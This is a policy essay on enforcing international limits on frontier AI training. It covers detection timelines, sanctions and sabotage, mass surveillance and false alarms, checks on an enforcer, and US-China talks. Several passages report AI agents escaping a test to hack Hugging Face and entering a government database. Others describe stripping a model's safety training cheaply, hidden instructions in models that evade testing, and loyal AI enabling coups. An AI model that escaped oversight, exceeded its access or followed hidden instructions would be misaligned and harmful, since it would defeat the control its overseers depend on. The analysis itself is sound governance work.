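Finding the site where a violation occurs is a large part of enforcing a limit, and the lower the limit, the smaller that site can be. At 40% of their top speed, about 24,000 H100s could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in 120 days. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, so about 240 would be enough to break it in the same time. Satellites would probably spot the larger site but not the smaller one. A stricter limit is therefore safer if governments can enforce it, but breaches of it are much easier to hide.

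Under the nuclear model, if a government refuses a request for inspection, the agency's board refers the case to the Security Council. The IAEA's board reported North Korea within weeks in 1993, so an AI agency could refer a case in time if its members wanted to. The Council would then have perhaps two or three months to agree on sanctions and wait for them to take effect. Nothing in the Council's record suggests that this would be enough time, unless a powerful member was prepared to use force.

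The certification body could withdraw the country's certificate, which would automatically trigger the trade bans. This would be quicker than going through the Security Council, but neither the bans nor a shortage of spare parts would by itself shut the site down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 unexpected interruptions from faulty processors or their memory in 54 days. At that rate, even if every interruption meant a lost chip, the site would lose only about 3% of its chips in 120 days. The government would have to decide that its exports mattered more than the model and stop the run. It might well do so, but it presumably knew about the trade bans when it built the site. If the data centre belonged to the army, the scheme would not apply.

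MIRI's treaty has deadlines that fit the case. The government must explain itself by day 5. If the council takes a week to order an inspection, inspectors can enter on day 13. If they need another week to establish a violation, 100 days remain for demands, sanctions and finally an air strike. None of the other institutions has such a timetable. But the treaty permits the United States and China to act without requiring them to do so, so a strike still depends on somebody being willing to carry it out.

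Members of a joint project could quickly agree that the data centre was illegal, but they would then need sanctions or force, like everyone else. The chip club could do better if the violator was renting its chips from a company in a member country, because the company could cut off access the same day. Chips with monthly licences would stop working by day 30. But a government building a secret data centre would look for smuggled, older or home-made chips that needed no licence.

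A saboteur could start immediately, though a simple cyberattack might achieve little. If the site saves a snapshot of the model every six hours, a crash delays training by at most six hours plus the time it takes to restart. Destroying half of the chips on the first day would roughly double the remaining training time to 240 days. Secretly corrupting the training might cause more delay, but only if the attackers already had access to the system. Bombing the building would be quicker and more certain, unless the government had copied the latest version of the model to another site with enough chips to finish it.

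If the violator were the United States or China, the Security Council could not act, because both countries have vetoes. Trade bans would hurt, but other countries might abandon them before the violator gave in. A country that left the joint project could continue with its own engineers, and the chip club could only slow its next model. Under MIRI's treaty, the accused country could veto the challenge inspection and any finding against itself, though its rival could still attack alone, as a protective action.

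The treaty's final sanction against a great power is therefore the same threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The treaty would still improve on the threat alone. Both sides would have agreed on a limit, and each would know where most of the other's chips were, so they would be less likely to attack by mistake. If one side refused an inspection, that would also warn the other. But a treaty would probably not persuade a government to bomb a Chinese or American data centre if it was otherwise unwilling to.

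After day 120, a missile could still destroy the data centre, but the model weights may already be on drives in a dozen other places.

### A small group with a downloaded model

In a second case, a dozen people download a powerful open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to break into hospital computers. They run it on two servers with eight H100 chips each. Removing the safeguards may be easy. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model with one graphics processor and less than $200.

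Threatening sabotage would not deter this group, because the threat is aimed at governments and the government where the group lives doesn't know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues address terrorists separately in their strategy, recommending that model weights be guarded and chips tracked. Guarding weights does not help once a developer has published them.

An inspection agency that watches large data centres would not notice the group either. MIRI's treaty would not cover them, because it applies only to groups of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, and they have exactly 16. They could do about a week of extra training on the model without having to tell anyone. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that it is not feasible to stop people from using weights already released. Their treaty would prevent much stronger models from appearing later, which would at least give the hospitals time to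 improve their defences.

A joint project with a real monopoly would have a similar effect, because it could withhold its weights permanently. It could also use its own models to find software flaws before criminals did. The chip club could make it harder to buy servers, but 16 chips are a tiny order, and the group could use second-hand ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues list "model locking" among the hardware controls that might restrict deployment. Even if this worked, it would not affect old chips running weights people had already downloaded.

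The certification scheme could help most here, because it works through national regulators. Its standards could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, and make them liable for harm if they did not. A certified country would also need officials who can investigate misuse. But import bans cannot stop people from downloading files. If a developer in an uncertified country publishes a model's weights, people in certified countries can download them within hours, so a single country with lax rules could supply everyone.

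## Who would restrain the enforcer?

A dozen people running a downloaded model on two servers look like any small business from outside, so finding them would mean watching many people who have done nothing wrong. A force that could find and stop such a group anywhere could also find the organisers of a strike or a newspaper's sources. Even if its founders meant well, its rulers could use it to stay in power, or somebody else could capture it through a coup, bribery or years of careful appointments. If it covered the whole world, no other government would remain to shelter its opponents or fight it.

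### A camera around every neck

The best-known description of such a force is the "High-tech Panopticon" in Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis. (Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon was a design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell.) Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the video and can ask for an explanation or send the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI systems and people watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system.

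Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The total is below 1% when GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries, but would have been slightly above it at 2019 market exchange rates. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of what the equipment and staff would cost. He thinks such a system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

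Bostrom concedes that ubiquitous surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who knew they were on the record might become blander and more cautious. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if followers of a bad ideology captured it, they might never let anyone try an alternative.

He argues that if anyone could make a devastating weapon from common materials, only surveillance of this kind would offer general protection. He considers the chance of such a weapon one reason to build the system, but gives no overall verdict on whether to build it. He would start with narrower measures, like the laboratory controls described earlier.

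Bostrom also considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off, since a new weapon might appear with only hours or days of warning. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home, "activated only by warrant" and used scrupulously for years. Sanchez warned that the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That is plausible, but a government that panicked later could use the cameras the careful project had installed.

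No country could easily opt out. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, other countries would have a strong case against such a state. But the strictest rule would then apply everywhere, whatever each country's voters had decided.

### Eight million false alarms

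Suppose that 800 of the world's eight billion people are dangerous, and that a screen catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 792 dangerous people and about eight million innocent ones, and it misses eight dangerous people. In general, if a share $b$ of the population is dangerous, and the screen catches a share $s$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

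$$\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}.$$

Here that is about one in 10,000. The screen sounds accurate, but innocent people outnumber dangerous ones by ten million to one.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Innocent people per dangerous person caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1 |

Bostrom expects that after several cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The screen in the example would have to be a hundred times more precise to reach even that ratio.

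If the software reassessed everyone from scratch each day with the same error rate, it would flag eight million innocent people each time, and each person could expect a visit or a call about once every three years. At an hour per case, this would require a million officers working eight-hour shifts.

A second screen would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 8,000 innocent people and 784 dangerous ones flagged. But its mistakes probably would be related, since if one program flags a chemistry teacher, the next is likely to do the same. The second screen would also take time and miss another eight dangerous people.

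Watching facilities avoids most of this problem because there are few of them. By the highest estimate given earlier, the world has 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. A screen that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce one or two false alarms, which inspectors could check by visiting. Nuclear material is even easier to track. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) reports that all the world's fissile uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a high-school gymnasium, and that it gives off detectable radiation. A camera in an enrichment plant also doesn't record who attends political meetings.

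Controls on equipment can also make it more practical to watch people. Suppose nobody can build the weapon without a particular machine, and 100,000 people have one, including 80 of the 800 dangerous people. The same screen would flag about 100 innocent owners and 79 dangerous ones. The other 720 dangerous people couldn't build the weapon until they got a machine. This is a strong reason to look for a scarce ingredient before watching everybody, but "easy nukes" have no scarce ingredient, and neither does a cyberattack by someone who already has the model and a computer.

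### Who declares the emergency?

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed that governments treat the survival of humanity as a security goal, much as they now treat the survival of the state. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, reply that this would also give whoever can speak for humanity the power to decide what threatens it and which rules to suspend. They draw on securitisation theory, which studies how calling something a threat to survival makes exceptional measures seem legitimate.

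Hobson and Corry distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border, while a risk is a condition that might lead to harm one day, like the spread of laboratory skills. Laboratory skills don't go away as an army eventually does, so emergency powers justified by them may never end. Hobson and Corry also fear that in practice "a global security elite" would pursue existential security through the existing hierarchies between countries.

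They treat Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security leads, which is somewhat unfair because Bostrom declined to give a verdict. Their argument shows that a peacekeeping institution needs rules on who can declare an emergency and how it ends, but not that the dangers are small. The rules are needed because the country that fears a technology most may also profit from denying it to others.

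The liberal case against surveillance relies on what governments have done with the powers they had. In the 1960s the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge suicide, even though the United States was a democracy with independent courts. After 2001 the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 an official privacy board said it could not find one case in which this had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In an Overcoming Bias post, Robin Hanson worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the official response to fears about nanotechnology. These examples suggest that governments would overrate the benefits of surveillance and that abuses could stay secret for years, though they don't prove that surveillance could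 never stop a catastrophe.

A tyranny in one country usually ends, sometimes because other countries defeat it or because its opponents organise abroad. A worldwide tyranny might not. Suppose an enforcer lowers the yearly chance of devastation from $r_0$ to $r_1$, but has a yearly chance $c$ of turning into a permanent tyranny that is $w$ times as bad as devastation. It is worth having only if

$$r_0-r_1 > w\,c.$$

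If an enforcer cuts the yearly risk of devastation from 0.5% to 0.1%, and tyranny and devastation are equally bad, the yearly chance of capture, $c$, has to be below 0.4%, or one capture in 250 years. Few national constitutions have lasted that long without a coup, a dictatorship or a conquest. Someone who thinks tyranny is only a quarter as bad as devastation could accept one capture in about 60 years. But tyranny could also be worse than devastation ($w > 1$), because people could eventually recover from Bostrom's minimum case of devastation, in which 15% of them die. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a small yearly chance of capture is enough to cancel a large gain in safety.

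### Limits that take time

Most ways of restraining an enforcer require somebody else's permission, which leaves it less time to stop a breakout.

One way to restrain the enforcer is to divide control among several keyholders, such as governments or courts. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 90% chance of approving a justified action and a 20% chance of approving an abusive one. The last column shows the average wait when all five are willing and each takes an exponentially distributed time that averages ten days.

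| Keys needed | Justified action approved | Abusive action approved | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 2 days |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 6% | 8 days |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% | 13 days |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 23 days |

Requiring three or four keys looks much better than requiring one or all five. A wait of 8 or 13 days leaves enough time to act if the violator needs four months, but not if it needs a week. The table's figures also depend on the keyholders being independent. If one government appoints three of them, it can approve anything that needs three keys.

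Judicial warrants divide control between investigators and a judge. They need not be slow, because a law can let officials act first and apply afterwards. American law allows emergency surveillance of suspected foreign agents for up to seven days before the government must apply to a special court. Acting first is less acceptable when the act is an air strike, which no judge can reverse. A judge who hears only the government's side, in secret, may also be a weak check. The American court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, but the government may have withdrawn or improved weak applications first, so the figure may exaggerate how compliant the court was.

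Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to stop acts that a very large majority of people strongly oppose, so it doesn't justify letting a world police force pursue tax evaders or dissidents. A mandate limited to a list of dangers causes almost no delay when the danger is already listed, but adding a new one takes time. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to its list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The convention already banned any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the delay affected only the duties to declare Novichoks and allow inspections. A treaty on AI could similarly combine a broad ban with a short list of things inspectors may look for.

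Sunset clauses make powers expire unless legislators renew them. They do not slow the enforcer while the powers last, but a violator can wait for the expiry date. They are also of little use unless legislators know what the enforcer has been doing and are willing to let its powers lapse. The Patriot Act, passed in the United States after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, and Congress then made 14 of them permanent. The remaining deadlines proved useful in 2015, when Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, but only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked the programme's existence.

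Another approach is to build data systems that reveal only the answer to an agreed question. Bostrom calls this "structured transparency", and would also require several independent parties to consent before the system could run. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could compare encrypted orders with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, and the checker would learn only whether there was a match. The check could take seconds, but any follow-up would take longer because, after a match, an officer would still need permission to find out whose order it was.

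In 2021 Apple announced a system of this kind to find known images of child abuse among photos users uploaded to its servers. It said the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be less than one in a trillion per year. That is far better than any screen for suspicious behaviour could achieve, because the software would only compare images with a list. Critics objected that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, such as political posters. Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Encryption hides everything that is not on the list, so the power to abuse such a system lies mostly with whoever writes the list. Requiring several rival governments to approve each new entry would help, but it would slow the response to new dangers.

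### Restraint without a world government

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, wants states to restrain one another without creating a powerful body above them. Nearly all the early thinkers who believed nuclear weapons required a new world order wanted a world state. They proposed many checks and balances for it, but Deudney says none seemed strong enough to rely on. He therefore proposes that governments remove the weapons that make a world state seem necessary, rather than build one and then look for ways to control it.

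Under Deudney's plan, no state or international body could have nuclear weapons ready for use. States would dismantle their weapons but keep the means to rebuild them at similar, heavily defended sites that the others could monitor. More than one authority would have to agree to any nuclear use. Countries would make matching changes to their own constitutions and could leave the union by an agreed procedure. Leaders who broke the rules would be personally liable in courts open to everyone. Deudney also suggests that the union might occasionally set off a nuclear weapon somewhere remote, with the responsible leaders sitting as close as safety allowed, so that they would not forget what it does.

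He says the aim is to "lengthen the fuse", the time between deciding to use a weapon and having one. This is a clever answer to the problem of delay because it lengthens the breakout to give a court or council time to act, whereas other designs try to fit them into a short one.

Deudney objects to a world state, but not to every form of world government. In his earlier book *Bounding Power*, he argues that security now requires a world government whose members restrain one another. He also argues that a world government, having no foreign enemies, would not need the army and concentrated power that make ordinary states dangerous.

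In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the historian Craig doubts that Deudney's arrangement of mutual restraint can work without a superior force. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so the arrangement would have to search for them and disarm states that cheat, which would require much of the power Deudney wants to avoid. Craig cites the American military chiefs, who said in 1946 that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would not be enough. He also expects the United States to dominate any liberal version of the arrangement, which would turn mutual restraint into rule by one country.

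Craig's point about cheating is more serious, and the problem gets worse the longer it takes to rebuild weapons. If honest states need 90 days to rebuild theirs, a state with ten hidden bombs has 90 days in which nobody can retaliate in kind. Deudney's plan therefore depends on a very good inventory of nuclear material. Craig's alternative, a world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, removes the danger from cheats only by making the danger from the enforcer as large as possible.

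As long as frontier AI training requires many chips, governments could delay a violator by keeping chips in small, separate groups. The violator would have to collect and connect them before training a model. No similar delay is possible for a finished model, which people can copy and run within hours.

### When the police are software

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch some 16 million people, plus a large network of informers. At that ratio, watching eight billion people would take about 45 million full-time staff, who would need pay and supervision, and some of them would leak secrets. Software that can understand speech and video removes most of that expense, so a government no longer has to choose whom to watch. Better software may also make fewer mistakes, but dangerous people are so rare that it would have to be far more accurate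 to avoid flagging mostly innocent people.

AI could also remove a ruler's need for human cooperation, which may matter even more. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union and, Bostrom notes, at one point held all three of its nuclear briefcases. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems loyal to one person would have no reason to refuse such an order. *AI-enabled coups* identifies the armed forces as the greatest worry, because military competition could push governments to adopt autonomous weapons before adequate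 safeguards exist.

An international enforcer with the world's most capable AI would be tempting to seize for the same reason. The joint project described earlier would face this danger if it succeeded in shutting down every rival. No other developer would have a comparable system to detect or resist a takeover, and the project's leaders might need only a few engineers to cooperate. In a note, Bostrom considers an extreme case in which an AI police force suppresses all resistance and robots replace human workers, so that a ruler no longer needs the population. He adds that such a ruler, being secure and very rich, would often also have less reason to harm people.

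Davidson and colleagues recommend rules for how governments may use advanced AI, closer oversight of frontier projects, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That way, a company that hid instructions in its AI could not control the whole police force. But this requires several frontier developers, each with weights that somebody could steal, so it conflicts with the plan to put all frontier development in one place.

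Davidson told a Future of Life Institute podcast that developers could also make AI systems follow the law rather than a leader's orders, and report suspicious activity to several people in power. Such systems could make some safeguards much faster. An independent AI reviewer might check a warrant application in seconds, so applying for a warrant would barely delay the enforcer.

However, somebody would have to verify that these systems follow the law and not whoever trained them, and no existing test can reliably rule out a hidden instruction. A plotter usually has to persuade many human officers, any of whom may report the plot, but might need to change only a single update to compromise thousands of copies of one model.

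## Would the major powers accept limits they could not veto?

Restraining an international enforcer would become necessary only if the strongest states first helped create one. These states have occasionally accepted rulings they could not block. Since 1995 a country that loses a dispute at the World Trade Organization has been unable to veto the ruling, which stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. In December 2003 the United States lifted tariffs on imported steel after losing such a case. But from 2017 it blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear appeals. Those disputes were about trade, whereas the American and Chinese governments both think AI affects their military power.

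### What governments told the Security Council

The Security Council has held formal meetings on AI since July 2023. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France convened it two months after AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

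The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Kratsios had told the Council much the same in September 2025 (Lexington Institute, *Kratsios On AI*), so the incidents of 2026 had not changed the American position on this.

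China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad support, according to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China founded in Shanghai. In another Council debate, on 24 November, he urged governments to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

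Much of this is a request for access to technology, which suits China because it cannot freely buy the best American chips. In the reported remarks, Fu did not offer to cap Chinese training runs or admit inspectors. China also has a veto in the Security Council, so it can support a leading role for the United Nations without accepting limits it could not block.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the United Kingdom would put control of AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He wants a single set of global standards for safe development. The G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so either could block an agreement there too. Its decisions are also not legally binding.

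Smaller countries have been more willing to call for control. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, says that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared on 21 September that AI must stay under human control. (Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.)

On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

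The General Assembly could adopt a framework over American objections but could not make it binding. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. A framework that neither country joined would leave out about 90% of that computing power.

The Security Council could in principle bind all states, but the Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) argues that the Council's permanent members do not agree enough to create even a new subsidiary body on AI. It recommends more modest changes, such as regular expert briefings and a clearer view of when AI amounts to a threat to peace under Chapter VII.

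### What an incident channel can do

Two days after Kratsios rejected global governance, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". The passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise nearly identical, and both include a promise of another exchange by the end of November.

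The precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, some messages between their leaders had taken many hours to arrive. The hotline carried text rather than speech to avoid misunderstandings from hurried translation. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help the ship.

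That message may have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding, but the hotline did not limit what either side could build. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The hotline also provided no verification, so Moscow had to trust Johnson's message or check it with its own ships and radar.

A channel for AI incidents could help in a similar way. Suppose an American company's agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. American officials could call to explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agent before Beijing ordered a reprisal. But a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could make the same call, so China would need its own evidence to tell whether the shutdown was an accident.

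The two governments would also have to decide what to report to each other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. He said the governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably meet it. Other experts mentioned accidental cyberattacks that cause serious physical or economic harm. A full report might reveal what a secret model can do, so each government has a reason to report late or leave things out.

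A channel for AI incidents would be most valuable during a crisis, but that is also when a government might refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What happened in November

The US and China were still developing their direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents when the US Treasury released remarks by its secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 November. He gave no starting date and did not explain how alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He said the governments also planned to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release.

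Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

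The agreement Bessent described is broader than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the word "involved" covers both an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets and one who approves each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

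Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, a shift for a president who had rejected most AI regulation. He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The leaders therefore discussed AI in November. Press accounts of the summit describe only the presidents' talks, so it is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the Dialogue. The announced results were a spoken principle and a promise of guardrails, with no limit that anyone could check. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

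### Advantage or distrust?

A government might refuse limits because it expects to win the race, or because it expects its rival to cheat. Let $R$ be the value to it of both sides stopping, $P$ the value of both continuing, and $S$ the value of stopping while the rival secretly continues. If it thinks the rival would comply with probability $p$, it should accept the limit when

$$pR+(1-p)S>P,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{P-S}{R-S}.$$

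With $R=10$, $P=4$ and $S=-10$, the government should accept if it is more than 70% sure that the rival would comply. Better inspections could raise its confidence. They could also give it earlier warning of cheating, which would make stopping alone less disastrous. If earlier warning raised $S$ to −2, the government would need to be only 50% sure.

Now suppose the government expects to win the race, so that $P$ is 12. Inspectors could not persuade it to accept limits, even if they made it certain that its rival would comply, because it values the race more than a perfect agreement.

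| What one could observe | If the main reason is advantage | If the main reason is distrust |
|---|---|---|
| The rival offers reliable inspections | The government still refuses | It becomes more willing |
| The rival catches up | The government becomes more willing | Its position changes little |
| Negotiators discuss the details | It objects to the limit itself | It objects to gaps in inspection and to going first |
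| Researchers propose joint work on verification | It has little interest | It wants to take part |

The American statements fit a desire for advantage better than a fear of Chinese cheating. Kratsios could have made his reported argument even if China had offered perfect inspections. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead and thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in early December that the United States insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He was speaking about strategy in general, not AI.

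Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, both governments may strongly want to keep developing AI, the United States to stay ahead and China because a freeze would leave it permanently behind.

There is also much distrust between the United States and China. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China objected, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But a government would want chip restrictions whether it meant to preserve its lead or to protect itself from a rival it expected to cheat, so they do not show which explanation is right.

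Public speeches are weak evidence of motive. A government that wants to win has good reason to blame its rival's dishonesty, and one that fears cheating may prefer to boast about its lead. Trump also objects to "globalist" control in itself. That objection would explain why he rejects a UN scheme but accepts guardrails negotiated with Xi, even if neither the desire to win nor distrust of rivals was decisive.

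One test would be to invite American and Chinese engineers to develop inspection devices together, using old chips and harmless models. Neither country would give up much of its lead by taking part. A government that wanted an agreement but feared cheating should be interested. If a government refused, that would suggest it did not want a limit even if others complied, although it might also refuse because it feared spies among the engineers.

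### Can shared danger change their minds?

Fear has led governments to reach agreements quickly before. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the hotline and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. By September, governments had negotiated a convention requiring early notification of accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

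In the model, a danger from the technology itself lowers $P$, the value of continuing the race. If the leader comes to believe it might lose control of its own systems, $P$ could fall from 12 to 4. The leader would then want an agreement if it trusted its rival enough.

A danger from the rival has the opposite effect. If $S$ falls from −10 to −30 because the rival's AI looks more threatening, the required confidence rises from 70% to 85%. Bessent has argued that American laboratories need their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. The same cyberattack could therefore lead one official to want a treaty and another to want a faster programme, depending on whom they blame.

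So far, governments have responded to alarm about AI with much more talk than restraint. In the General Assembly's September debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. A UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Yet the United States still rejected global governance, and China did not publicly offer to limit its own frontier models.

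The incidents have had some effect, since Trump now says that superintelligence "may be too super" and has promised guardrails. Less than five months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face, so it is also early to conclude that the danger will not change policy. But the attack, which damaged a company, was less frightening than the Cuban crisis, when two leaders thought they might be days from nuclear war. Counting on a worse accident to produce an agreement would be reckless, because the damage might be irreversible.

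### Agreements that need less consent

The easiest way to reduce the number of vetoes is to start with fewer countries. If each country whose consent is necessary had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, all five permanent members of the Security Council would agree only 17% of the time, and two countries would agree 49% of the time. (Real governments influence one another, so this is only a rough guide.)

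The 1963 test ban began with three countries and then opened to the rest. More than a hundred signed it, but the three founders kept a veto over amendments. France and China refused to join and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980, respectively. If the United States and China agreed on a limit for AI, they could also invite others to join, perhaps offering them chips in return. The deal would cover most of the world's largest AI clusters from the start. But both founders would have to want the limit, and other countries might resent rules written without them. Mia Mottley, Barbados's prime minister, said at the Bridgetown summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

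A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons might attract more support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested it to the Security Council as a narrow agreement that every country could accept, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Most governments already want to keep such weapons from terrorists. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, so his administration does not seem to oppose every form of international verification in this area.

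The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons "whatever their origin or method of production", and Resolution 1540 requires governments to keep them from private groups, so another declaration would add almost nothing. A useful agreement would require each government to make its developers test whether their models give dangerous help with biology, and fix any problems they found, before release. Outsiders still could not check a secret military model. The agreement would also have to allow models that help design vaccines, which need much of the same knowledge.

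Common testing standards need the least consent, because measuring a model does not oblige anyone to stop building it. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wants comparable assessments and common terms, and that he told the Barbados summit not to assume one model of regulation for every country. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei both asked the Council for shared tests. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. If American and Chinese laboratories used the same test, each government would at least know what the other meant by a "safe" model.

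Many countries could not run the tests themselves and would have to rely on results from richer countries or the developers, unless the United Nations or somebody else paid for their training. A UN official said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six.

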